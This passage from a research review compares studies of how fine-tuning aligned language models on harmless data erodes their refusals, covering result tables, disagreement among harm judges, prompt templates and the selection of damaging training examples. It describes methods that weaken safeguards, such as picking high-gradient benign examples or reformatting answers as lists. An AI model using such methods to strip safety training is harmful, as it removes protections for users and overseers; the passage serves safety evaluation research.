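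| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | SAMSum; SQL; GSM8K | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 Turbo, grade 5 | 1.5 | 23.4; 15.4; 3.3 | 21.9; 13.9; 1.8 | 3 |
| | Gemma-1.1-7B | SAMSum; SQL; GSM8K | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 Turbo, grade 5 | 1.8 | 2.0; 2.8; 2.9 | 0.2; 1.0; 1.1 | 3 |
| *SaLoRA* | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, ranks 16; 32 | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 23.7; 31.7 | 23.7; 31.7 | |
| | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Commonsense, ranks 16; 32 | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 7.8; 5.8 | 7.8; 5.8 | |
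| | Llama-2-13b-Chat | Alpaca, ranks 16; 32 | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 15.7; 13.8 | 15.7; 13.8 | |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, ranks 16; 32 | AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 1.4 | 11.7; 8.7 | 10.3; 7.3 | |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* | Qwen2.5-7B | AG News | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca: full 100; full 5,000; LoRA 100; LoRA 5,000 | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 6.2 | 75.4; 71.2; 2.4; 44.8 | 69.2; 65.0; −3.8; 38.6 | 2 |
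| | Qwen2.5-7B | The same four | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 7.3 | 63.6; 57.9; 4.5; 9.1 | 56.3; 50.6; −2.8; 1.8 | 2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly, 100 examples | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 6.2; 7.3 | 66.9; 73.6 | 60.7; 66.3 | 2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B with 256; 10,000 extra safety examples | Alpaca, 100 examples | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 0 | 85.7; 59.6 | 85.7; 59.6 | 2 |
| *LoX* | Llama-2-7B, less aligned | GSM8K; Alpaca | AdvBench | GPT model | 0 | 47; 69 | 47; 69 | |
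| | Llama-2-7B, more aligned | GSM8K; Alpaca; Dolly | AdvBench | GPT model | 0 | 11; 32; 52 | 11; 32; 52 | |
| | Mistral-7B, less aligned | GSM8K; Alpaca | AdvBench | GPT model | 0 | 12; 80 | 12; 80 | |
| | Mistral-7B, more aligned | GSM8K; Alpaca | AdvBench | GPT model | 0 | 22; 69 | 22; 69 | |
| *Vaccine* | Llama2-7B, laboratory-aligned | SST-2 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails classifier | | 48.6 | | |
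| *Lisa* | Llama2-7B, laboratory-aligned | SST-2 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails classifier | 33.9 | 34.6 | 0.7 | |
| *Booster* | Llama2-7B, laboratory-aligned | SST-2 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails classifier | | 1.3 | at most 1.3 | |
| *Antidote* | Llama2-7B, laboratory-aligned | SST-2 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails classifier | | 52.3 | | |
| Zong and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Cleaned LLaVA data, full; LoRA | AdvBench | Keywords | 3.3 | 5.8; 6.0 | 2.5; 2.7 | |
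| | Vicuna 13B | Cleaned LLaVA data, full; LoRA | AdvBench | Keywords | 0.4 | 1.7; 1.0 | 1.4; 0.6 | |
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Eight single-task runs | HarmI | HarmBench classifier | 0 | 0 in all eight | 0 | |
| | Llama-3 8B; GPT-3.5 | PIQA | HarmI | HarmBench classifier | 0 | 0; 0.2 | 0; 0.2 | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Seven tasks | Three lists | Llama Guard 3 | | 14.0 to 31.0 | | |
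| | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven tasks | Three lists | Llama Guard 3 | | 15.6 to 21.1 | | |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Llama-3-8B | Code; summaries; science; all three in turn | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 5.8 | 30.4; 28.7; 10.4; 33.5 | 24.6; 22.9; 4.6; 27.7 | 1 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | All three in turn | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 2.1 | 8.5 | 6.4 | |
| Seth and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics; code; Dolly; medical; legal | Seven lists | Not refused | 19.7 | 22.5; 48.9; 59.6; 43.5; 48.1 | 2.8; 29.2; 39.9; 23.8; 28.4 | 1 |
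| | Llama-3.2-3B | The same five | Seven lists | Not refused | 21.9 | 27.5; 86.4; 66.1; 37.6; 57.8 | 5.6; 64.5; 44.2; 15.7; 35.9 | 1 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics; code; Dolly | Seven lists | Not refused | 29.9 | 29.9; 52.8; 56.3 | 0; 22.9; 26.4 | 1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics; code; Dolly | Seven lists | Not refused | 34.5 | 39.1; 34.8; 65.6 | 4.6; 0.3; 31.1 | 1 |
| *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* | Llama 3B instruct | Harmless data | | Not refused | 18 | 5 | −13 | |

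### How many rise, stay flat or fall?

Excluding the original study, 91 results have both a starting rate and a final one. Of these, 66 rise by more than one point, 5 fall by more than one point, and 20 change by one point or less. Counting by paper avoids giving too much weight to papers with many experiments. Nine of the 13 papers behind these results report at least one rise of more than a point.

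The type of data separates the results better than anything else in the table. Of the 31 results from general instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and OpenOrca), 29 rise, and the two exceptions both come from LoRA training on 100 examples. Of the other 60 results, most of them from single tasks, 37 rise.

This tally depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. Half of the flat results come from Eiras and colleagues, and if the table had used their other list, HarmQ, all nine of their Llama runs would have ended below the starting rate. The choice of list also matters for Lyu and colleagues, whose five GSM8K settings produced rises of only 0.1 to 10.6 points on AdvBench.

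### Does sharing a judge narrow the range?

It does so only a little.

| Judge | Results | Lowest erosion | Highest erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, grade 5 only | 20 | −4.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | −3.8 | 85.7 |
| Another GPT model (*LoX*) | 9 | 11 | 80 |
| Keyword list | 8 | −0.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9 | 1.0 | 31.7 |
| HarmBench classifier | 15 | 0 | 27.7 |
| BeaverTails classifier | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
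| Share of requests not refused | 17 | −13 | 64.5 |

Five of the eight groups still span more than 45 points. The GPT-4o mini results span almost 90 points, though they all come from one paper with one list of requests.

### The closest pair

The two most similar experiments are the Alpaca runs on Llama-2-7b-Chat by Qi and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues. The mean grade GPT-4 assigned (a separate measure from the keyword count in the table) rose by 0.74 in the first and by 1.19 in the second, about 1.6 times as much.

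The closest thing to a direct replication confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Lyu and colleagues also repeated this experiment and found that the training didn't improve the model's ability to follow instructions, as measured by AlpacaEval, so a customer might have had little reason to keep the fine-tuned model.

### How much could be chance?

A test uses a limited number of requests, and a different set would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests it is

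√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The original rate of 16.1%, measured on 330 requests, has a standard error of √(0.161 × 0.839/330) = 0.020, or 2 percentage points. The measured rate should fall within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

With ten requests and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that combines Vaccine and Booster on ten requests. Their paper has no row in the table because it has no undefended model and the fine-tuning data were entirely harmful. After that training, a model with only Booster refused five of the ten requests and the combined version refused two. A significance test gave *p* = 0.35, so chance could easily explain the gap. When the team trained and tested the combined version again with the same settings, it refused four. Akram and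 colleagues disclose all of this and estimate that reliably telling 50% from 20% would take about forty requests per model, and telling 50% from 40% several hundred.

The formula breaks down when a model gives no harmful answers, because it then gives a standard error of zero. By a common rule of thumb, zero out of *n* is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. With 100 requests, the zeros in *LoX* are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far smaller than rises of 11 to 80 points.

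Erosion is a difference between two rates, so both contribute error. Researchers test the model on the same requests before and after fine-tuning, so they can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which considers only the requests where the verdict changed. In *Lisa*, the count of unsafe answers rose from 339 to 346 out of 1,000. If seven answers turned unsafe and none turned safe, that would be fairly good evidence of a small real effect (*p* = 0.016). If 100 turned unsafe and 93 turned safe, the same rise would not be evidence of an effect. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so the paired test needs the verdict on each request. Pairing matters less when the starting rate is near zero, as in the original Alpaca run, where the standard error is about 2 points with or without it.

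Chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the gap between the closest pair. The standard error of a mean grade is the standard deviation of the grades divided by √*n*. The standard deviation can't be calculated from either paper's mean, but it is largest if every answer gets either a 1 or a 5. Even then, the standard error of the gap between the two rises is about 0.14, and the gap is 0.45, more than three times as large.

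Random variation in training adds to the error from the requests. In the GSM8K runs by Lyu and colleagues, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 0.8 and 3.7 points. If a typical result has an error of 3 points from the requests and 4 from the seed, its total error is 5 points, because the squares of independent errors add. The difference between two such results then has an error of about 7 points, so two experiments with the same true erosion should rarely differ by more than 14.

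Chance variation of that size can explain many of the flat results and some of the falls, but not a spread of more than 80 points. The 4.5-point drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Why a pooled average would mislead

A meta-analysis combines several studies into one weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This works well when the studies estimate the same quantity and differ mainly by chance. When the true effects differ, statisticians call the results heterogeneous. A common measure, *I*², estimates the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error.

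When Llama-2-7b-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, safety eroded by 15.8 points in the original study, 23.7 in *SaLoRA* at rank 16 and 83.6 in the study by Hsu and colleagues. The precision-weighted average is 45 points, with *I*² above 99%. None of the three results is within 20 points of that average, so it is a poor summary of them. Without the keyword-list result from Hsu and colleagues, the other two differ by 7.9 points with a standard error of about 4, which is just about compatible with chance.

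The usual remedy is a random-effects model, which allows each study its own true effect and estimates the average and spread of those effects. But it treats the studies as a sample from a wider population, and it's hard to say what that population would be here. Each team chose models, tasks and settings to suit its own defence rather than to represent what customers do. The average would shift if somebody ran ten more mathematics tasks. It would also mix units, since some papers count answers without a refusal phrase and others count answers that GPT-4 grades 5.

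Fine-tuning on harmless data usually makes an aligned model answer harmful requests more often, and almost always does so when the data are general instructions. When the data cover a single task, the result ranges from no change to a rise of more than 60 points. The size of the change is hard to interpret without knowing the model, training data, training settings, test requests and judge.

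## How much of the spread comes from how harm is measured?

Much of the spread comes from how harm is measured, and some of the clearest evidence is in the original study. Qi and colleagues used five judges to score the same set of answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave before and after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca. The measured erosion was 33.3 points with one judge and 0.3 with another.

### What each judge counts

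The simplest judge is a keyword list, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Hsu and colleagues used a list of 29 entries, including "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!".

GPT-4 grading takes more into account, since the prompt includes the request and the developer's usage policy. In the rubric for OpenAI's policy, the grades mean roughly this:

| Grade | What the answer does |
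|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, or steers towards something the policy allows |
| 2 | Gives a warning, or only general and neutral information |
| 3 | Gives related content without precautions, but nothing glaringly inappropriate |
| 4 | Includes clearly prohibited content, but doesn't directly do what the user wanted |
| 5 | Does what the user wanted, in full |

Qi et al. and Lyu et al. exclude responses scored 4 from the rates they report, but *DataShield* counts them. A model that often produces prohibited material without fully doing what the user asked would therefore look much more harmful in *DataShield*.

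The BeaverTails classifier behind the harmful scores in *Vaccine*, *Lisa* and *Booster* gives no grades, only a label of safe or unsafe.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Its evaluator is a small Mistral model trained on 2,640 human judgements. It labels an answer as fulfilment if the answer contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. Other answers count as refusals, including nonsense and answers that open with "Sure" but offer nothing useful.

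These rules can give different results for the same reply. Suppose a user asks for a fake one-star review of the café next door, and the model replies, "One-star reviews usually mention slow service, cold food or a rude waiter."

| Judge | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | Successful attack, since there is no refusal phrase |
| GPT-4 grade | 3 |
| Share of grade 5 | Not harmful |
| BeaverTails classifier | Safe, since the sentence is harmless by itself |
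| *SORRY-Bench* evaluator | Refusal, since the user still has no review |

A model that answered every request this way would have an attack success rate of 100% by the keyword list and 0% by the grade-5 rule.

### Five judges on the same answers

Here are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch on Alpaca.

| Judge | Before | After | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 11.2% | 44.6% | 33.3 |
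| GPT-4, grade 5 only | 5.5% | 31.8% | 26.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| Detoxify | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

The last three tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, so they miss most malware and most politely worded scams. None of the baselines compared earlier relies on them, so the 7-point gap between the first two rows is a better guide to how much the choice of judge matters in practice.

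Subtracting the starting rate removes a judge's errors only if those errors stay the same after fine-tuning. Here they changed, with the keyword rate 5.7 points above the GPT-4 rate before training and 12.8 points above it afterwards. Fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its willingness to help, and a keyword list can't separate the two effects.

Keyword lists also make errors in both directions. One model, asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, wrote an article concluding that there was no good evidence of a link. The keyword list counted this as a successful attack, while GPT-4 gave it a 1. Another answer explained how to knock a website offline, then added that doing so was illegal and unethical. The keyword list counted this as a refusal because of those two words, while GPT-4 gave it a 5.

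### An 86.67% success rate and a mean grade of 2.25

*Safe LoRA* reports the largest erosion for Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, 83.6 points, measured with a keyword list. GPT-4 gave the same model's answers a mean grade of 2.25. Since every grade is at least 1, at most (2.25 − 1)/4, or about 31%, of the answers can have received a 5.

At most 103 of the 330 answers were grade 5s. The keyword list counted 286 successes, so at least 183 of those fell short of full compliance. Before fine-tuning, the mean was 1.058, and by the same reasoning at most 1.5% of answers were grade 5s. The grade-5 rate therefore rose by at most 31 percentage points.

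The true share is probably somewhat below that limit. Qi and colleagues published both the mean score and the share of answers scored 5 for five benign runs, and the share was between 79% and 87% of the maximum that the mean allowed. If the same held for Hsu and colleagues, about 25% to 27% of their answers received a 5. That estimate is very close to the 25.2% that Qi and colleagues found with LoRA. Hsu and colleagues' result may therefore look like the most extreme in the comparison only because they used an unusual judge.

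If roughly 26% of the answers did receive a 5, the mean is so low that at least 130 of the keyword successes must have received a 1. These could be refusals in words that the list doesn't include, or answers that drifted onto something harmless. The model's general answer quality, as measured by MT-Bench, also fell from 6.31 to 5.06 out of 10.

### AdvBench against DirectHarm4

The choice of test requests can matter as much as the judge. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with a plain chat template, the rate of fully harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 0.19%, or one in 520, to 0.26%. A team that tested only on AdvBench would have reported no erosion, but on DirectHarm4 the rate rose from 2.75% to 11.00%.

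Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4 because they noticed that some fine-tuned models behaved well on AdvBench but still answered other harmful requests. They started with about ten categories and kept the four that produced harmful answers more easily: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 generated most of the 100 requests in each category, and the researchers checked them by hand.

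The list will therefore tend to show more erosion than a representative sample of harmful requests would. This makes it a sensitive test for damage, which someone testing a defence needs, but a poor estimate of the average damage. AdvBench, by contrast, can miss damage to models such as Llama-2-7b-Chat, which still refuse nearly all of its requests after they have stopped refusing some others.

These are the rates of harmful answers for four fine-tuned models, all with the plain chat template.

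| Model and training data | AdvBench, before → after | DirectHarm4, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, GSM8K | 0.19% → 0.26% | 2.75% → 11.00% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, OpenOrca | 0.19% → 2.12% | 2.75% → 36.25% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, ChatDoctor | 0% → 1.15% | 4.50% → 3.05% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 1.92% → 0.58% | 27.25% → 22.75% |

The medical data in ChatDoctor made the model more harmful as measured on one list and less harmful on the other, although each change amounts to only about six answers. The OpenOrca result is more worrying because the measured rise was 1.9 points on one list and 33.5 on the other.

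Some apparent disagreements between papers shrink when their results are compared on requests from the same benchmark. Eiras and colleagues found no erosion after training Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, while Lyu and colleagues found a rise of 8.3 points or more on DirectHarm4. But Eiras and colleagues took their main requests from AdvBench, where Lyu and colleagues found a rise of less than 0.1 points with the plain template.

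### When a model can no longer answer

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write a useful answer, and the score for a broken answer depends on the judge. A keyword list counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while the grade-5 rule should count it as harmless because it doesn't do what the user wanted.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the most common dataset in these experiments, can make a model's answers worse. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on it, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with a reference model's, fell from 82.92% to about 26%. Such a model may refuse fewer harmful requests but also be worse at carrying out the ones it accepts. In that case, the grade-5 rate would understate the drop in refusals.

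The longer Alpaca runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo hint at this. Between three and five epochs, the grade-5 rate fell by about four points, but the keyword rate barely moved, from 37.9% to 37.3%. If the model had started refusing again, the keyword rate should have fallen too. It seems more likely that the model was still accepting the requests but answering them less well, as Qi and colleagues suspected.

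Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure capability alongside safety. Customers fine-tune a model to make it better at something, so safety tests should use the version a customer would keep. Without a capability goal, the choice of learning rate, LoRA rank and number of epochs is arbitrary, and so is the amount of safety erosion that results.

Their 80 training runs combined four chat models, five datasets and four LoRA settings. They tested safety after each epoch and also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text. A very high value is a sign that the answers no longer make sense.

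Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. For each, the table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, using the version with the highest task accuracy. All the runs are unprotected and use ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science with reasoning | ARC (one-letter answers) | BoolQ (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
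| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two largest rises in the table, 21.7 and 29.0 points, both come from Qwen models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama Guard marked many of their single-letter replies as unsafe, so these rises probably reflect lost ability much more than lost safety. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B, trained on BoolQ, for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked that as unsafe too.

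The GSM8K and science columns are easier to trust because the training answers contain whole sentences. No model's rate rises by more than 2 points in either column, and Qwen3-4B becomes much safer. A customer who kept the most accurate version would have seen little safety erosion on these tasks, at least as scored by this judge.

Even so, the conclusion depends on which requests are used. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell well below its starting level on the *SORRY-Bench* requests but rose above it on 500 clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, and nearly two-thirds of the study's 1,840 requests come from BeaverTails.

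The choice of judge can also change the conclusion, even when the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used the *SORRY-Bench* evaluator on models trained on Alpaca. It generally counted more answers as compliance than Llama Guard counted as harmful, which suggests that models often answer a harmful request in a safe way. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two judges' scores often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, so whether longer training appears to restore safety or erode it further can depend on the judge.

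Choosing the most accurate version is sensible, and reporting perplexity would have shown immediately that the ARC results were suspect. Researchers would still need another way to choose a judge and a list of requests.

### How well do judges agree with people and each other?

*SORRY-Bench* checked several judges against 4,400 answers that people had labelled as fulfilment or refusal. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for its own evaluator, 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.39 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.37 for a keyword list. The paper's evaluator had an advantage because it had trained on labels from the same project. Llama Guard 2 was at a disadvantage because its purpose is to find unsafe content, which isn't quite the same as fulfilment.

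In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) also found substantial disagreement among eight judges, which they ran on 1,040 answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The answers came from an attack that adds a computed string of characters to each AdvBench request, and one of the researchers labelled them all by hand. All eight judges agreed that 918 answers were harmless and that 10 were harmful. They mostly agreed about plain refusals, which are easy to judge, but split on the other 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

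Agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for a GPT-4o prompt with explicit criteria. The keyword list reached 0.69, far higher than in *SORRY-Bench*, so a good validation result on one set of answers may not carry over to another. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On the same 1-to-5 grades, it was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

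Two of the judges also ranked the two models' safety in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2's rate at 4.4% and Llama-3's at 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. OpenAI Moderation flagged many of Llama-3's refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

Judges are more likely to agree on the direction of an effect when it is large. Wan and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, which disables a model's internal signal for refusing. Every judge rated it far more successful than the first, though the difference ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. If the same holds for fine-tuning, judges will usually agree that a large loss of safety has happened but disagree about its size. With small changes, they could disagree about whether safety fell or rose. The models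 in these tests had not been fine-tuned further, so the exact figures may not apply to fine-tuning.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges and found an overall agreement of only about 0.23 (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges). Some of the disagreement was systematic, with judges that look for compliance differing from those that check the text against a list of hazards. Three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, agreed more, with pairwise scores of 0.47 to 0.66. In a harder test, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often did little better than chance on answers to attack prompts that another judge had already flagged.

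In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a GPT-4o mini judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had labelled safe. The sample was split evenly between answers the judge had labelled safe and unsafe, whereas most answers from a typical chat model are refusals. If 13% of the answers labelled safe were also harmful for a typical chat model, a reported harm rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because plain refusals are easier to judge than the answers in this sample, some of which came from unaligned models. Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini, so their high rates after fine-tuning may, if anything, be too low.

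Researchers could reduce the confusion by saying what they mean by harm, but many don't. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest relied on an earlier paper's definition or left the decision to the judge.

Much of the spread would remain even with better measurement. Using one judge and one list of requests, Guo and colleagues found erosion ranging from −3.8 to 69.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Alpaca. Lost ability may distort some of those results, but the difference must originate in the training.

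## How much of the spread comes from how the model was trained?

Training choices account for much of the spread that remains. With the same model, data, test requests and judge, changing the prompt template moved erosion from 8 points to 42. Choosing different harmless examples from one public dataset moved the final rate of unsafe answers from 0.4% to 45%. The learning rate and batch size can also have large effects. The random seed usually matters less, but on Alpaca its effect may be larger than the earlier estimate of chance variation.

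### The prompt template

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five templates and three seeds for each. Every run lasted six epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

The templates differ by only a few lines. Of the two plain-text templates, one labels the request "Question" and the reply "Answer", and the other opens with Alpaca's standard sentence about completing an instruction. The three chat templates add the markers that Llama-2-7b-Chat expects around a user's turn. Plain chat adds little else, and Alpaca chat adds Alpaca's sentence. Safety chat adds Meta's recommended system prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content.

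The table gives the rates of fully harmful answers on DirectHarm4 when training and testing used the same template, together with accuracy on GSM8K.

| Template | Harmful answers, before → after | Erosion | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.75% → 40.08% | 28.3 | 15.3% → 33.0% |
| Alpaca text | 16.25% → 57.50% | 41.3 | 9.1% → 34.0% |
| Plain chat | 2.75% → 11.00% | 8.3 | 20.3% → 33.4% |
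| Alpaca chat | 4.75% → 46.42% | 41.7 | 20.6% → 33.1% |
| Safety chat | 0.00% → 18.08% | 18.1 | 6.5% → 33.5% |

The five models' accuracies in mathematics differed by only about one point, while their rates of harmful answers ranged from 11% to 57.5%. A customer who chose a template for its task performance would have had no reason to pick the safest one. Testing the most accurate version, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend, would not have settled which of the five harmful-answer rates to report either.

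Part of the gap existed before training, since the model was already less safe with the text templates. Subtracting the starting rates still leaves a spread of 33 points. The safety prompt brought the starting rate down to zero, but the model then lost more safety during training than it did with plain chat.

According to Lyu and colleagues, the original 2023 study used the Alpaca chat template. That template produced the largest erosion on both GSM8K and OpenOrca, so the 2023 study may have found more erosion than it would have with most other templates. But neither comparison used the Alpaca data.

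The choice of template can determine whether a baseline counts as a replication. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 gave harmful answers to between 43% and 56% of the DirectHarm4 requests with four of the templates, which is too high a starting rate for a test of erosion. With the safety prompt, the rate rose 43.5 points after training on GSM8K, from 4.5% to 48.0%. The comparison of baselines left out this model family because of its high starting rates.

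### Why a different test template often preserves refusals

Lyu and colleagues also tested each model with templates it had not seen in fine-tuning. These are the rates of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 for the three chat templates.

| Template in training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca chat | Tested with safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 9.42% | 0.42% |
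| Alpaca text | 4.92% | 11.00% | 0.08% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca chat | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety chat | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In each column, the model trained with the same template has the highest rate. Every training example pairs that template with a direct answer, so the model may come to associate the template with answering. A request in a different template would then trigger that association less strongly and leave more of the old behaviour in place.

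The safety prompt fits this account. If the prompt appears in training, it always comes before a harmless question that the model should answer, so the model may learn to ignore it. If it appears only in testing, it remains mostly effective. Lyu and colleagues base their defence on this effect, but they say the mechanism is not well understood.

They also wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With plain chat, the model's rate on these requests rose from 4% to 22%, while its rate on AdvBench stayed below 0.3%. A request that resembles the training data can therefore bring out the new habit, as a similar wrapper can. But all 100 requests are variations on a single AdvBench item, so they cover only one kind of harm.

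Testing a model with a different template from the one used in training does not always reduce harmful answers. The model trained with plain chat gave more harmful answers with Alpaca chat (20.50%) than with plain chat (11.00%). GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 27.25% to 36.25% when it was trained with the safety prompt and tested without it. Most defence papers, like the original study, use one template throughout, so they test the model under conditions that tend to produce more harmful answers.

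### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken refusals most. Their main method uses gradients. A gradient gives, for every weight in the model, the effect that a small change in that weight would have on the loss. If the model takes one training step on a harmless example *z* with learning rate η, its loss on another example *z′* falls by about

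η⟨∇ℓ(*z*), ∇ℓ(*z′*)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If *z′* is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large value means training on the harmless *z* makes the harmful answer more likely.

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and averaged the gradients for harmful answers (*g*_harm) and for safe answers to the same requests (*g*_safe). They then scored each harmless example by

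⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_harm⟩ − ⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_safe⟩.

A simpler method compares the model's internal state at the end of each harmless answer with its state at the end of a harmful one.

To test the scores, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 selected examples for five epochs at a batch size of 20, for a total of 25 updates. GPT-3.5 graded the model's answers to the 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of answers graded 5, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0%.

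| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 most harmful by internal state | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 most harmful by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| 100 least harmful by gradient | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The worst 100 Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which produced a rate of 65.8%. The method was less successful at finding safe examples in Dolly, where the 100 with the lowest scores did more damage on average than a random sample.

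Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. He et al. checked this by training on 100 randomly chosen list examples from Alpaca, which gave 39.4%, and on 100 mathematics examples, which gave 56.3%.

They then kept the 100 random Alpaca examples but rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The subject matter had hardly changed, so this is strong evidence that the format of an answer can erode safety by itself. It also fits the finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that fine-tuning affects the opening words most, since a model that has learned to begin with "1. The first step is" may no longer begin with "I'm sorry".

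The mathematics result is harder to reconcile with other work. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems gave a rate of 41.0% on AdvBench, while accuracy rose only from 18.4% to 21.0%. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K for much longer and reached about 33% accuracy, but found rates of only 0.3% to 10.8% on the same AdvBench requests. The two teams used different judges, and the 41.0% had a standard deviation of 17.5 points, but neither fact seems enough to explain the difference. Later training cannot simply have repaired early damage either, because Lyu and colleagues found that harm on DirectHarm4 generally grew as training continued.

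### Short labels and open-ended answers

The evidence that short answers are safer to train on is less direct. Training on SST-2, AG News and several multiple-choice tasks left refusals almost unchanged in most baselines, while training on summaries, code and general instructions often reduced them considerably. But these tasks also differ in subject, difficulty and wording, and none of the experiments shortened the answers while keeping everything else the same.

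One plausible reason is that a model soon learns to predict a one-word label almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero, and further training barely changes the weights. An open-ended answer gives the model something to imitate in every sentence, including how to open a helpful reply.

However, short answers do not produce small gradients at the start. He and colleagues found that their raw scores favoured short examples and had to rescale the gradients to correct this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* and noted that high-scoring short examples did not always weaken safety more.

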